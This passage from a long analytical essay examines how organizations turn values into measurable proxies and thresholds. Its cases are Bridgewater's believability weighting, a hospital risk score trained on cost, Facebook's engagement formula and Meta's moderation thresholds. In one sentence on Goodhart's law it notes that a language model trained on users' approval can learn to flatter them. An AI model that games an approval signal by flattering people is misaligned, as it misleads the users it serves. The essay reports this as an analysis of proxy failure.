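and the proposal fails. If the founder's weight were 2, the weighted average would be exactly 6 and the proposal would pass, so the decision depends on whether that weight is above 2. At a weight of 5, it would take eight colleagues scoring 8 to outvote the founder.

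Giving the founder's opinion more weight makes sense if he is more likely to be right. The opinion of someone who has traded bonds successfully for thirty years should probably count for more on bonds than a recent graduate's. Dawes found that equal weights predicted better than the weights implied by experts' judgments, which gives some reason for caution. But he was weighting facts about a case, not people's opinions, so the comparison is loose.

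The weighted vote was not always final. Many decisions had a "Responsible Party", one person who answered for the result. Dalio's *Use believability weighting as a tool rather than a substitute for decision* describes the vote as a way of "supplementing and challenging" that person's decision. Responsible Parties could overrule it "only at their peril", because the results would show who was right. In the longer account on his website, Dalio says that the vote prevailed for some types of decision, and that for others the Responsible Party had to try to resolve the dispute before overruling it. He adds that in forty years he never decided against the weighted vote himself, though he "argued like hell" for what he thought best.

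### What could lower the founder's weight

That record is hard to interpret, because a vote will seldom go against someone whose own vote has a very high weight. The record is good evidence of restraint only if the founder's weight could fall.

Poor ratings from colleagues were one way a person's believability could fall. But the app also weighted each rating by the rater's own believability, which can protect people at the top. Suppose ten colleagues rate the founder. Five critics give a 3 and five admirers give a 9, so the plain average is 6. The founder rates the critics badly and the admirers well, until each admirer has three times the weight of each critic. The founder's rating is now (5 × 3 + 15 × 9)/20 = 7.5, even though no colleague has changed their rating. This could happen without anyone intending to rig the system.

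Copeland alleges that Bridgewater deliberately rigged the software in Dalio's favor. According to The Deep Dive's *Ray Dalio Couldn’t Stand Not Being the Most ‘Believable’ Person at Bridgewater*, Copeland's book *The Fund* describes an early version that ranked two employees above Dalio. Dalio thought believability should cascade down from him, so the firm added a rule that made him the baseline and his rating "numerically bulletproof to negative feedback". Allbery's (2024) review, *The Fund, by Rob Copeland*, adds the book's claim that employees hurried to mark down any colleague whom Dalio had marked down. Copeland told Rational Reminder that people who worked on the technology had confirmed the rigging, and that Bridgewater "doesn't deny it".

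The firm had earlier told Financial Advisor that Dalio was among the most believable people there, but that other believable employees could still overrule him. Former employees, however, told the magazine that everyone had to bend to his way. The firm's statement and Copeland's allegation are mathematically compatible, because in the example above eight colleagues could outvote the founder even if he always kept the highest weight. But a guaranteed top rating would contradict the principle on Dalio's website that the criteria for believability must be objective and trusted by everybody. An outsider would need the code and a history of the weights to settle the matter.

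### The replies to Copeland's book

Dalio and the firm reject the book as a whole. Dalio's *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates* calls it a sensational and inaccurate tabloid book, based on negative rumors and the accounts of dismissed employees, by an author whom Bridgewater had turned down for a job. He points out that about a third of employees have stayed for over ten years and that the average client has stayed for twelve. *Ray Dalio slams ‘tragedy’ of a New York Times journalist’s shocking book* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he went further on stage in Abu Dhabi, saying that a fact-checker had found over 400 cases in which Copeland made up key points, and that Copeland had invented a conversation that both people in the room said never happened.

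In its statement, the firm calls the overall narrative "ridiculous". Bar Dea (2023) told staff in *CEO Nir Bar Dea's Statement to the Bridgewater Community* that much of the book was false but that answering it point by point would be a distraction.

Copeland told Daniel that he stood behind the book entirely and that neither Dalio nor Bridgewater had substantively criticized its facts. Neither had announced plans to sue by then. The Deep Dive checked Dalio's complaint that the preface admits to made-up dialogue and found a line explaining that some dialogue comes from the speaker and some from others who were in the room or heard about it afterward. It also reports Copeland's version of the job application, that he applied once early in his career and later withdrew partway through after a recruiter approached him.

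Long-serving staff and loyal clients are evidence against the view that the firm was unbearable and badly run, but they have little bearing on how the software calculated one man's rating. Copeland's account of that calculation relies largely on insiders whom readers cannot question, and the public replies to the book do not address it specifically. His allegation is more detailed than the denials, but it remains unproven.

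### How much of the investing followed the rules

According to Copeland, Dalio said at a public event in 2015 that about 99 percent of Bridgewater's trades were automated. But Copeland writes that fewer than a fifth of the firm's roughly 2,000 employees worked on investing or related research, and that only about ten, the "circle of trust", saw how the firm chose its trades. By his account, only Dalio's opinion really mattered in the main fund, Pure Alpha. If Dalio wanted to bet against the dollar, as he did without success for about a decade after the 2008 crisis, the fund made the bet. Lawyers for Dalio and the firm replied that the system makes the decisions 98 percent of the time, and that it is false to suggest that Dalio calls the shots.

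The meaning of the 98 percent figure depends on whether it counts trades or money. If a fund makes 98 trades of $10 million each by rule and two trades of $490 million each on somebody's instinct, the rules decide 98 percent of the trades but only half of the money. It also matters when the rules were written. Copeland told Rational Reminder that if members of the inner circle think something is going to happen, "they get to call that a rule". A rule that somebody writes on Monday to justify a trade on Tuesday would count as systematic, even if nobody had tested it.

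Harry Markopolos, an investigator known for his early warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Bridgewater was a Ponzi scheme. Copeland writes that the commission was satisfied that the firm did invest its clients' money, and that the commission has brought no public charges. Its finding does not show who or what chose the trades.

### Market results and the lack of a test for management

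Trading rules at least produce results that their owner can check, because every position makes or loses money. Copeland, though critical of the firm, calls its performance through about 2005 "superlative" and credits it with adopting rules early. In 2008 its main fund gained 9 percent while stocks fell 37 percent, but from 2011 to 2016 its returns were in the low single digits. These figures don't show how much of the performance came from the rules rather than Dalio's discretion, or from skill rather than luck, but years of weak returns give a firm a reason to re-examine its rules.

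Copeland says that after a poor 2017, members of the circle of trust went through Dalio's own past investment ideas and found that he was right about as often as he was wrong. According to Copeland, Dalio crumpled up the page and threw it away. The lawyers say that nobody commissioned such research or held a meeting to discuss it. If the study did exist, its result would be less damning than it sounds, since an investor can be wrong half the time and still profit if the gains are larger than the losses. But it is the sort of evidence that ought to affect a believability rating on investing.

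No market price shows whether Dots make people better at their jobs. Dalio credits the Principles with his success. Copeland says they contributed nothing, because Bridgewater's best years came before them. Neither argument is strong. Dalio can't compare Bridgewater's results with what they would have been without the Principles, and Copeland overlooks other changes that could explain the timing, including the spread of computerized rivals, which he describes.

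The firm could have run a partial test. Its app calculated both weighted and unweighted averages, so it could have collected the votes in which they conflicted, waited for the outcomes, and counted how often the weighted average was right. This would work well for inflation forecasts but less well for promotions, because the firm never finds out how the rejected candidate would have done. Neither Dalio nor Bridgewater appears to have published such a count.

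The management rules, which included grading people on 75 attributes, might also have helped unintentionally by distracting employees from overriding the investment rules. Axios' *Crying staff, strippers, filthy poems* recalls a 2016 joke by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who imagined that a computer ran the fund and that its main problem was keeping 1,500 employees too busy to interfere. If overriding a good rule usually costs money, the distraction could be worth something, though it would be a strange reason to grade employees this way.

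### Bridgewater since Dalio

Dalio gave up his role as co-chief investment officer and his voting rights in October 2022, Institutional Investor reported. Copeland maintains that Dalio kept weighing in. Bridgewater has since revised its principles. In "Bridgewater's Idea Meritocracy", the firm keeps several of Dalio's, including radical truth and radical transparency, but calls its culture and principles "a living, breathing thing" that the chief executive and leadership team are responsible for changing. It says feedback matters most when it flows from people with less power to people with more, and it treats outcomes as the "objective check" on how well the system works.

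The statement does not mention believability weighting. The firm may still use some version of it, but an office is now responsible for the rules instead of Dalio, who wrote them. If the Principles Operating System had gone into full use as the Journal described it, this revision would have caused drift, because the software would have kept applying Dalio's rules after the firm's leaders had changed them.

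Bridgewater wants to automate more of its investment reasoning. Its *AIA Labs* describes the older approach as an "expert system", in which computers apply causal relationships that people have worked out. AIA Labs, a unit under co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen, is building an "artificial investor" that would do all the work human investors do. Bridgewater says the lab's systems already manage billions of dollars. It has also said that it uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity alongside its own technology.

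In its account, the lab emphasizes that markets constantly evolve and that the future is not like the past, a view very different from "timeless and universal". It also presents markets as a test that no system can hack or memorize, but this is true only of future prices. A language model may have been trained on text about the crash of 2008, in which case a back-test on that year would overstate its ability. Bridgewater warns in its risk notice that the outputs of such tools will "inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error". In October 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, the lab was extending its methods across the firm, while one of its founding members said that keeping autonomous agents from creating security and operational risks was still unsolved.

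Bridgewater (2026) presented one of the lab's tools, Pat (the Pocket Analyst Tool), at a conference in May 2026. Pat does research but does not trade, and McManus said that hundreds of investment staff use it every day. It draws on some fifty years of recorded rules and reasoning, going back to the legal pad. ZenML's *LLMOps database* notes that the firm had kept these records in a form that both people and machines could read. An investor might ask whether a conflict in the Middle East will repeat past oil shocks. One language-model program discusses the question with the investor and writes a detailed plan, and another turns the plan into code. Ordinary software then checks the code every time. In the firm's tests, the same plan led to identical code 95 percent of the time. That measures only consistency, since a plan based on an outdated rule would consistently produce the same wrong analysis.

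Pat also has a procedure for replacing old rules. Any user, whatever their rank, can press a button to teach Pat when they think it should have done better. The software identifies what went wrong, writes a test that the current version fails, and edits Pat's store of knowledge until it passes. It then reruns all the earlier tests to check that the edit broke nothing, and a person reviews the change before it reaches everyone else. But two experienced investors may teach Pat opposite lessons, and then the reviewer has to decide whose judgment the firm will use.

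## Choosing something measurable to stand for the value

Software can only rank cases by things that appear in data. An investment firm can look up its profits, but a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has no record of how much help each one needs, and a platform that wants to bring friends closer has no measure of closeness. The hospital and the platform therefore have to choose a proxy. When a model learns from past records, the proxy is usually its label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. A model can predict its label accurately and still lead to decisions that nobody wanted, and the usual accuracy tests will miss this because they compare the predictions with the label.

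### Why a proxy that worked can stop working

Suppose a platform uses comments as a proxy for how much people value the contact they have through a post. Then

P = V + U

where P is the number of comments, V is the number that come from contact people value, and U is the number that come from anything else, such as quarrels. If U hardly varies in past data, P tracks V closely, and an analyst who checks will find a high correlation.

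The platform starts showing posts with many comments to more people, so publishers now gain from comments of either kind. An hour of work on a friendly post might bring 20 comments from valued contact and 2 from quarrels, while an hour on a provocative post might bring 5 and 60. A publisher who switches to provocative posts raises P from 22 to 65 and cuts V by three-quarters. The old data did not show this problem because few people had a reason to write provocative posts before the change.

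A milder version of the problem occurs even if nobody changes their behavior, because picking the highest scores also picks the cases where U happens to be high. If V and U are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, half of a top post's lead over the average post comes from U.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. A measure can still work as a target if the easiest way to raise it is to do what the organization wants, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a little too strong. The risk is greatest when the measure is easy to raise in other ways, as when a language model trained on users' approval learns to flatter them.

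Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr described "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". One of his examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward research, and then find that professors neglect their students. In such cases, A may never have been a good guide to B. A proxy that was wrong from the start produces an initial gap, while drift occurs when a proxy becomes less accurate because people chase the score. An organization can often tell which problem it has by applying the proxy to cases from before the system started, when nobody had a reason to chase the score.

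### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need the help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see its inputs, its predictions and the label it was built to predict.

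Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but did not use their race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

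At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. To estimate how many places this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

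The software was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes other than lack of coverage, including transport, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that treatment patients cannot get is by definition cheaper. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs.

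The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3 percent of patients accounted for. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
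| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models are fairly similar on the first three measures, and a hospital could have defended using any of the models. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

Doctors' discretion corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

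When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The researchers agreed to keep working with the manufacturer, unpaid, on a future version of the product. Soon after the paper appeared, New York's regulators told the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to stop using the software unless the company could show that it did not discriminate. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools. The study's figures describe the software as it worked more than a decade ago.

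This proxy was wrong from the start. Nobody had to manipulate it, and the gap was already present in ordinary claims data.

### Three targets for the same loan applicants

The lender described earlier faces a similar choice of label. It predicts the chance that an applicant will default within two years and declines anyone above 5 percent. It could instead try to predict its profit on the loan, or how much the loan would help the borrower.

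Suppose three people each ask for $10,000. A surgeon wants a new kitchen and will repay early, so the lender would earn only $300 in interest. A courier wants a van in order to take better-paid work, and would pay $800. A shop worker who is often a few weeks late would pay $1,500 in interest and fees. If a borrower defaults, the lender loses $5,000. The lender's expected profit is

(1 − p) × income − p × 5,000

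where p is the chance of default. For the borrower, suppose a repaid loan is worth $200 to the surgeon, $3,500 to the courier and $100 to the shop worker after all charges, while a default does each of them $8,000 of harm.

| Applicant | Chance of default | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1% (best) | $247 (worst) | $118 |
| Courier | 4% | $568 | $3,040 (best) |
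| Shop worker | 6% (worst) | $1,110 (best) | −$386 (worst) |

Each target ranks a different applicant first. Under the 5 percent rule, the lender rejects its most profitable customer. Under the profit target, it favors the only applicant whom the loan would leave worse off on average. A lender whose principle is to lend to people who "can and will repay" has not specified which target it wants.

The targets also differ in how easily the lender can observe them. After two years, its own records show who fell behind. Profit takes longer to establish and depends on how the lender allocates its costs. The lender may never learn whether the van led to better work. Even a lender that cares about all three will find it much easier to model who falls behind.

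### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal for Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that passive consumption, notably of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report that drew on internal documents, describes how the company put this goal into numbers.

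The measure was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned thirty. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, a photograph with 100 likes earned 100 points and a post with four significant comments earned 120, even if the commenters were insulting each other.

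Facebook chose these numbers after surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction. An internal memo later found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, but that the extra weight on reshares and comments outweighed the benefit. Consistent with the survey, favoring close connections seems to have worked, while the weight on types of interaction did the damage.

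In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists reached similar conclusions, finding that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the change. The party's shift is an example of Goodhart's law, but an angry comment was a poor sign of valued contact even before any party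 changed its tactics.

The emoji weights attracted the most attention. Merrill and Oremus (2021) trace them through the documents in a Washington Post report, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. Every emoji reaction was worth five likes in 2017, and a staff member warned that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. Facebook cut the value to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found angry reactions much more often on misinformation and "toxic" posts, but managers dropped a plan to value the emotions differently. In 2020 the company reduced all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

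Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's article dwells on anger even though the fivefold weight applied to all five new emoji. The objection has some merit. According to a 2020 document, users made 429 million angry clicks a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry clicks would have produced under 2 percent of the points from those three buttons. They could still matter a great deal to the posts that attracted them, but the thirty-point comments probably mattered more overall.

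Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that the company had a team to track down those exploits. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't explain why the company took until 2020 to give anger a lower weight than the other reactions.

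Facebook no longer uses the 2018 formula. In August 2021 it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. From 2022 it filled more of the feed with recommended posts from accounts people did not follow. In January 2025 its parent company, Meta, said it would show more political content again. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta in an antitrust case and found that Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends.

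### Does drift have a direction?

In these examples, the chosen number was easier to obtain than the thing it stood for. The management scholar Shuang Liu has proposed a theory of why this keeps happening, based on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between two kinds of instruction. A purposive program sets a goal and leaves the means open, as in "help the sickest patients". A conditional program is an if-then rule, as in "enroll anyone above the 97th percentile". Liu argues that algorithms gradually turn purposive programs into conditional ones, because some aims are easier than others to codify, measure and apply at scale.

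Codifying an aim means deciding what it requires. A court can interpret an unclear law, but participants in a workshop reported by Albiston and colleagues noted that no "code court" exists to rule on whether a program implements a policy correctly. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (2025) observes that staff evaluation systems leave out mentoring and informal leadership because these are hard to measure.

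In Shuang Liu's account, the change has three stages. The algorithm favors specific aims over general ones, the organization writes more rules to suit it, and the broader goals fall out of use, starting with economic aims. The theory treats the hoped-for arrangement, in which automation frees staff to think about strategy, as unstable because the system takes up people's attention and their skill at open-ended judgment declines. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a related process, "epistemic drift", in which people gradually adopt the machine's criteria as their own.

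The theory is conceptual and has no data of its own, so the cases are a useful test. An Australian welfare program fits it best. Lindebaum, Glaser and colleagues (2022), in MIT Sloan Management Review, explain that officials used to compare the income that benefit recipients reported with tax records, and staff then investigated any mismatch to decide whether the person had been overpaid. The system that became known as "robodebt" replaced that judgment with an if-then rule that was easy to apply to everyone. The government presumed that every mismatch was an overpayment and sent a demand for the money. By 2019 it had identified over 734,000 supposed overpayments, worth 2 billion Australian dollars, and had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing.

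In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a Facebook team working on harmful content, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Her memo of the meeting with Zuckerberg records that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." By then Facebook was judging a correction to its proxy, MSI, partly by how much the correction would affect MSI.

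The hospital case fits less well. Cost was the economic, codified and measurable choice, but the manufacturer later moved toward health using the same data and training methods, so the direction was reversible. The study also has no record of how doctors chose patients before the software arrived, so it cannot show that their judgment declined. Bridgewater is also a partial counterexample. It graded employees on hard-to-measure qualities such as "Dealing With Ambiguity", which suggests that organizations sometimes measure such qualities badly instead of dropping them.

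The cases support the claim that ease of measurement influences which proxy an organization first chooses. They give much weaker support to the claim of continuing drift in one direction. Robodebt and the MSI formula were deliberate changes, whereas the theory concerns unplanned change. All three scandals are also well known because something went wrong, so a proper test would follow the goals and rules of many organizations for years, including those that never made the news.

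### Perhaps the proxy was the priority

All of this assumes that the organization wanted something other than what it measured. Kerr doubted that this is always true. He listed hypocrisy among the causes of the folly, because some people who reward A while claiming to hope for B are getting what they want.

There is a good case that the real aim of Facebook's formula was engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and according to Hagey and Horwitz the company feared that people might eventually stop using the site. Internal training videos and memos gave this as a reason for the change, alongside well-being. The formula succeeded by that standard, since tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. If engagement was the real aim, the software matched the company's judgment fairly well, but that judgment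 differed from what Zuckerberg told the public.

The best evidence of what an organization values is what it does once it knows the proxy's effects, particularly when correcting them means giving up something else it wants. Suppose a change would cut views of misinformation by 10 percent and comments by 1 percent. The company's decision shows whether it values those comments more than the reduction in misinformation. If the change had no downside for the company, accepting it would show only that the company cares at least a little about reducing misinformation.

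Facebook's record on this test is mixed. In the spring of 2020 it removed the boost for likely reshares from civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but would not accept a material loss of MSI, which is fairly strong evidence that engagement came first outside those categories. The delay over the angry emoji is harder to interpret. A staff member attributed it to caution about treating some emotions as better than others, and colleagues had pointed out that anger can be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. Activity did not fall when the company finally made the change, so that decision is weak evidence of what it would have sacrificed.

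The hospital software looks more like an honest mistake. Its manufacturer checked the finding on its own data and helped design a new label, an index that still included cost. Saving money was one of the program's aims, but total cost was a poor label even for that purpose, because these programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies. In the researchers' experiment, the patients ranked highest by a model trained on avoidable cost accounted for more of that cost than those ranked highest by a model trained on total cost, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget had a reason to change the label. The group chosen by the avoidable-cost model also included more Black patients.

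How quickly other organizations correct their proxies would help to separate the two readings. If a company corrects a proxy within weeks when it hurts revenue but takes years when it hurts users, the proxy probably reflects the company's priorities. Minutes from the original design meetings would help too, especially if they show that someone proposed a better measure and why the others turned it down.

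## Setting thresholds and copying decisions in content moderation

A proxy gives each case a score, but somebody has to choose the score at which the software acts. Almost any threshold lets through some posts that break the rules and catches some that don't, so whoever sets it is deciding which mistakes the platform would rather make. Platforms tend to treat this choice as an engineering setting.

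### What a threshold implies about two kinds of mistake

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Let W be the cost of a wrongful removal, which is a false positive, and M the cost of a miss, which is a false negative. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is pM. Removal is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

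p > W / (W + M)

By the same formula, anyone who sets a threshold of t acts as if W/M were t/(1 − t), even if they have never considered that ratio.

| Threshold | Implied cost of a wrongful removal, compared with a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 times as bad |
| 0.80 | 4 times as bad |
| 0.50 | equally bad |
| 0.40 | two-thirds as bad |
| 0.25 | one-third as bad |

Moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.25 therefore changes the implied ratio by a factor of twelve.

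By the same arithmetic, the lender that declines anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of default is treating a default as 19 times as bad as turning away a customer who would have repaid. But it stood to earn $800 or lose $5,000 on the courier's loan, which would justify a limit of 800/5,800, or about 14 percent. If nobody at the lender can explain the difference, the 5 percent limit probably isn't a considered judgment.

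The formula works only if p is a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. If only 60 percent of the posts that score 0.8 break the rules, a threshold of 0.8 implies a ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, instead of 4. The harm done by a mistake also varies from post to post. Wrongly removing a holiday photograph does less harm than wrongly removing evidence of a killing, and a platform that uses one threshold for both is relying on an average of those harms.

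Platforms can also send doubtful posts to a person. Suppose W is 4, M is 1, and a review adds a loss of 0.2 and always gets the right answer. Removing a post without review gives the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.95, and leaving it up without review does so when p is below 0.20. People should review everything in between. If reviewers become unavailable, a single cut-off at 0.80 replaces the two, and the software starts making both kinds of mistake that reviewers used to catch.

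### Lower thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram, which Meta owns. Managers made the automatic filters stricter, then tightened them again for the Palestinian territories alone, according to *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (Schechner, Horwitz and colleagues, 2023), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on internal documents.

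A December 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Warren repeats the Journal's figures. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only when its systems were 80 percent certain that it broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40 percent across much of the Middle East and then to 25 percent for the Palestinian territories. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* also takes these figures from the Journal, so they have a single origin.

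If the scores were accurate probabilities, Meta had gone from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as a third as bad. About three out of four Palestinian comments that scored just over 0.25 would have broken no rule. Some lowering of the threshold is easy to defend, because threats and incitement can do more harm during a war, but setting a different threshold for one group of people is harder to justify.

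According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson said that more Palestinian comments were breaking the rules, so the company had to lower the threshold for them to get the same results as elsewhere. This aim is coherent, but it equalizes what readers see rather than how the software treats writers. A comment with a 30 percent chance of breaking the rules stayed visible if it came from Egypt but disappeared if it came from the West Bank. Under the formula, a higher rate of violations is not enough to justify a lower threshold, because an accurate classifier would already give more of the comments high scores. Meta would also have to believe that a missed violation did more harm when a Palestinian wrote it, or that its classifier scored Palestinian comments too low.

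Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic, so the classifier may well have been inaccurate. The lower setting was much less harsh than it looks if half of the comments that scored 0.25 actually broke the rules, and harsher if only a tenth did. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee wrote in an internal forum that what the company was saying and doing seemed "completely opposed".

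The Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2020 to review its moderation decisions, confirmed part of the Journal's account. Meta told the Board that it had temporarily lowered the thresholds for removing content under its policies on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Board gave no percentages, and it described the measures as covering content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, without mentioning a separate setting for Palestinians. The Journal and the Board may have been describing different systems, since the Journal's figures are for hiding comments and the Board was discussing removals.

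The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes how Meta handled a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed the video in November and rejected the user's appeal, both times because of a classifier's score and without human review. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Board had picked the case.

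The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures. It objected to removing graphic material that people share to document or condemn possible war crimes, particularly when few journalists could get into Gaza. It also noted that the problem in the first days had been terrorists broadcasting their own atrocities, and that this was no longer so by November. In terms of the formula, the Board thought that W had risen and M had fallen since October 7, but the lower thresholds were still in place on December 11.

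Meta did soften the consequences in one respect by withholding the "strikes", or penalty points against an account, that normally follow when its software removes a copy of a banned video. Less harmful mistakes justify a lower threshold. If withholding the strike halves W from 4 to 2, the threshold should fall from 0.80 to 0.67. The Board thought withholding strikes helped but was not enough, because the user still can't show anybody the video.

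It is unclear when the emergency ended. Meta said it would give no further updates on the cases because the Board had made no recommendations, according to PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos of Israel-Hamas war*. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), published the following September, calls the lower thresholds temporary but gives no date for their return to normal.

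The Board had separately asked Meta to explain publicly how it sets thresholds. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta marked that request complete. In its summary, Meta specifically mentions only the thresholds for penalizing accounts.

### Higher thresholds from January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a change in the opposite direction. Meta would use its filters mainly for illegal content and serious violations, act on lesser violations only after a user reported them, and require much more certainty before taking anything down. He said the tradeoff was that Meta would catch less bad content but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

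That sounds like a change of values, with Meta now giving more weight to wrongful removals. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation Policies* described it as a tacit admission that Meta's AI could not handle nuanced moderation at scale. A company would raise its thresholds for either reason. If Meta had only discovered that its classifiers were overconfident, the higher thresholds would have brought the software closer to what the company had always wanted.

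According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75 percent. Raising thresholds was only one cause. Meta also switched off some inaccurate systems and added layers of review.

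A company can reduce its wrongful removals by removing fewer posts overall. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, and a year later removes 400, 37 of them wrongly. Wrongful removals have fallen by 75 percent, but the share of removals that are wrong has fallen only from 15 to about 9 percent. The company has also removed 487 fewer posts that broke the rules.

Meta later began to publish precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported worldwide precision above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram, and said that less than 0.1 percent of all content was removed by mistake. But people post hundreds of billions of items on the two platforms each quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion would be 200 million mistaken removals. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91 percent on Facebook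 and 92 percent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

These figures don't show what the thresholds are, because precision is an average over all removals and a threshold is the minimum probability for removing a post. If 900 posts each have a 95 percent chance of breaking the rules and another 100 each have a 50 percent chance, removing them all gives a precision of 90.5 percent with a threshold of only 50 percent.

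Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. It says prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. Graphic violence is the clearest exception, but its increase is easy to miss because each report compares only neighboring periods.

| Period | Graphic violence, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
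|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | higher again | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
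| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

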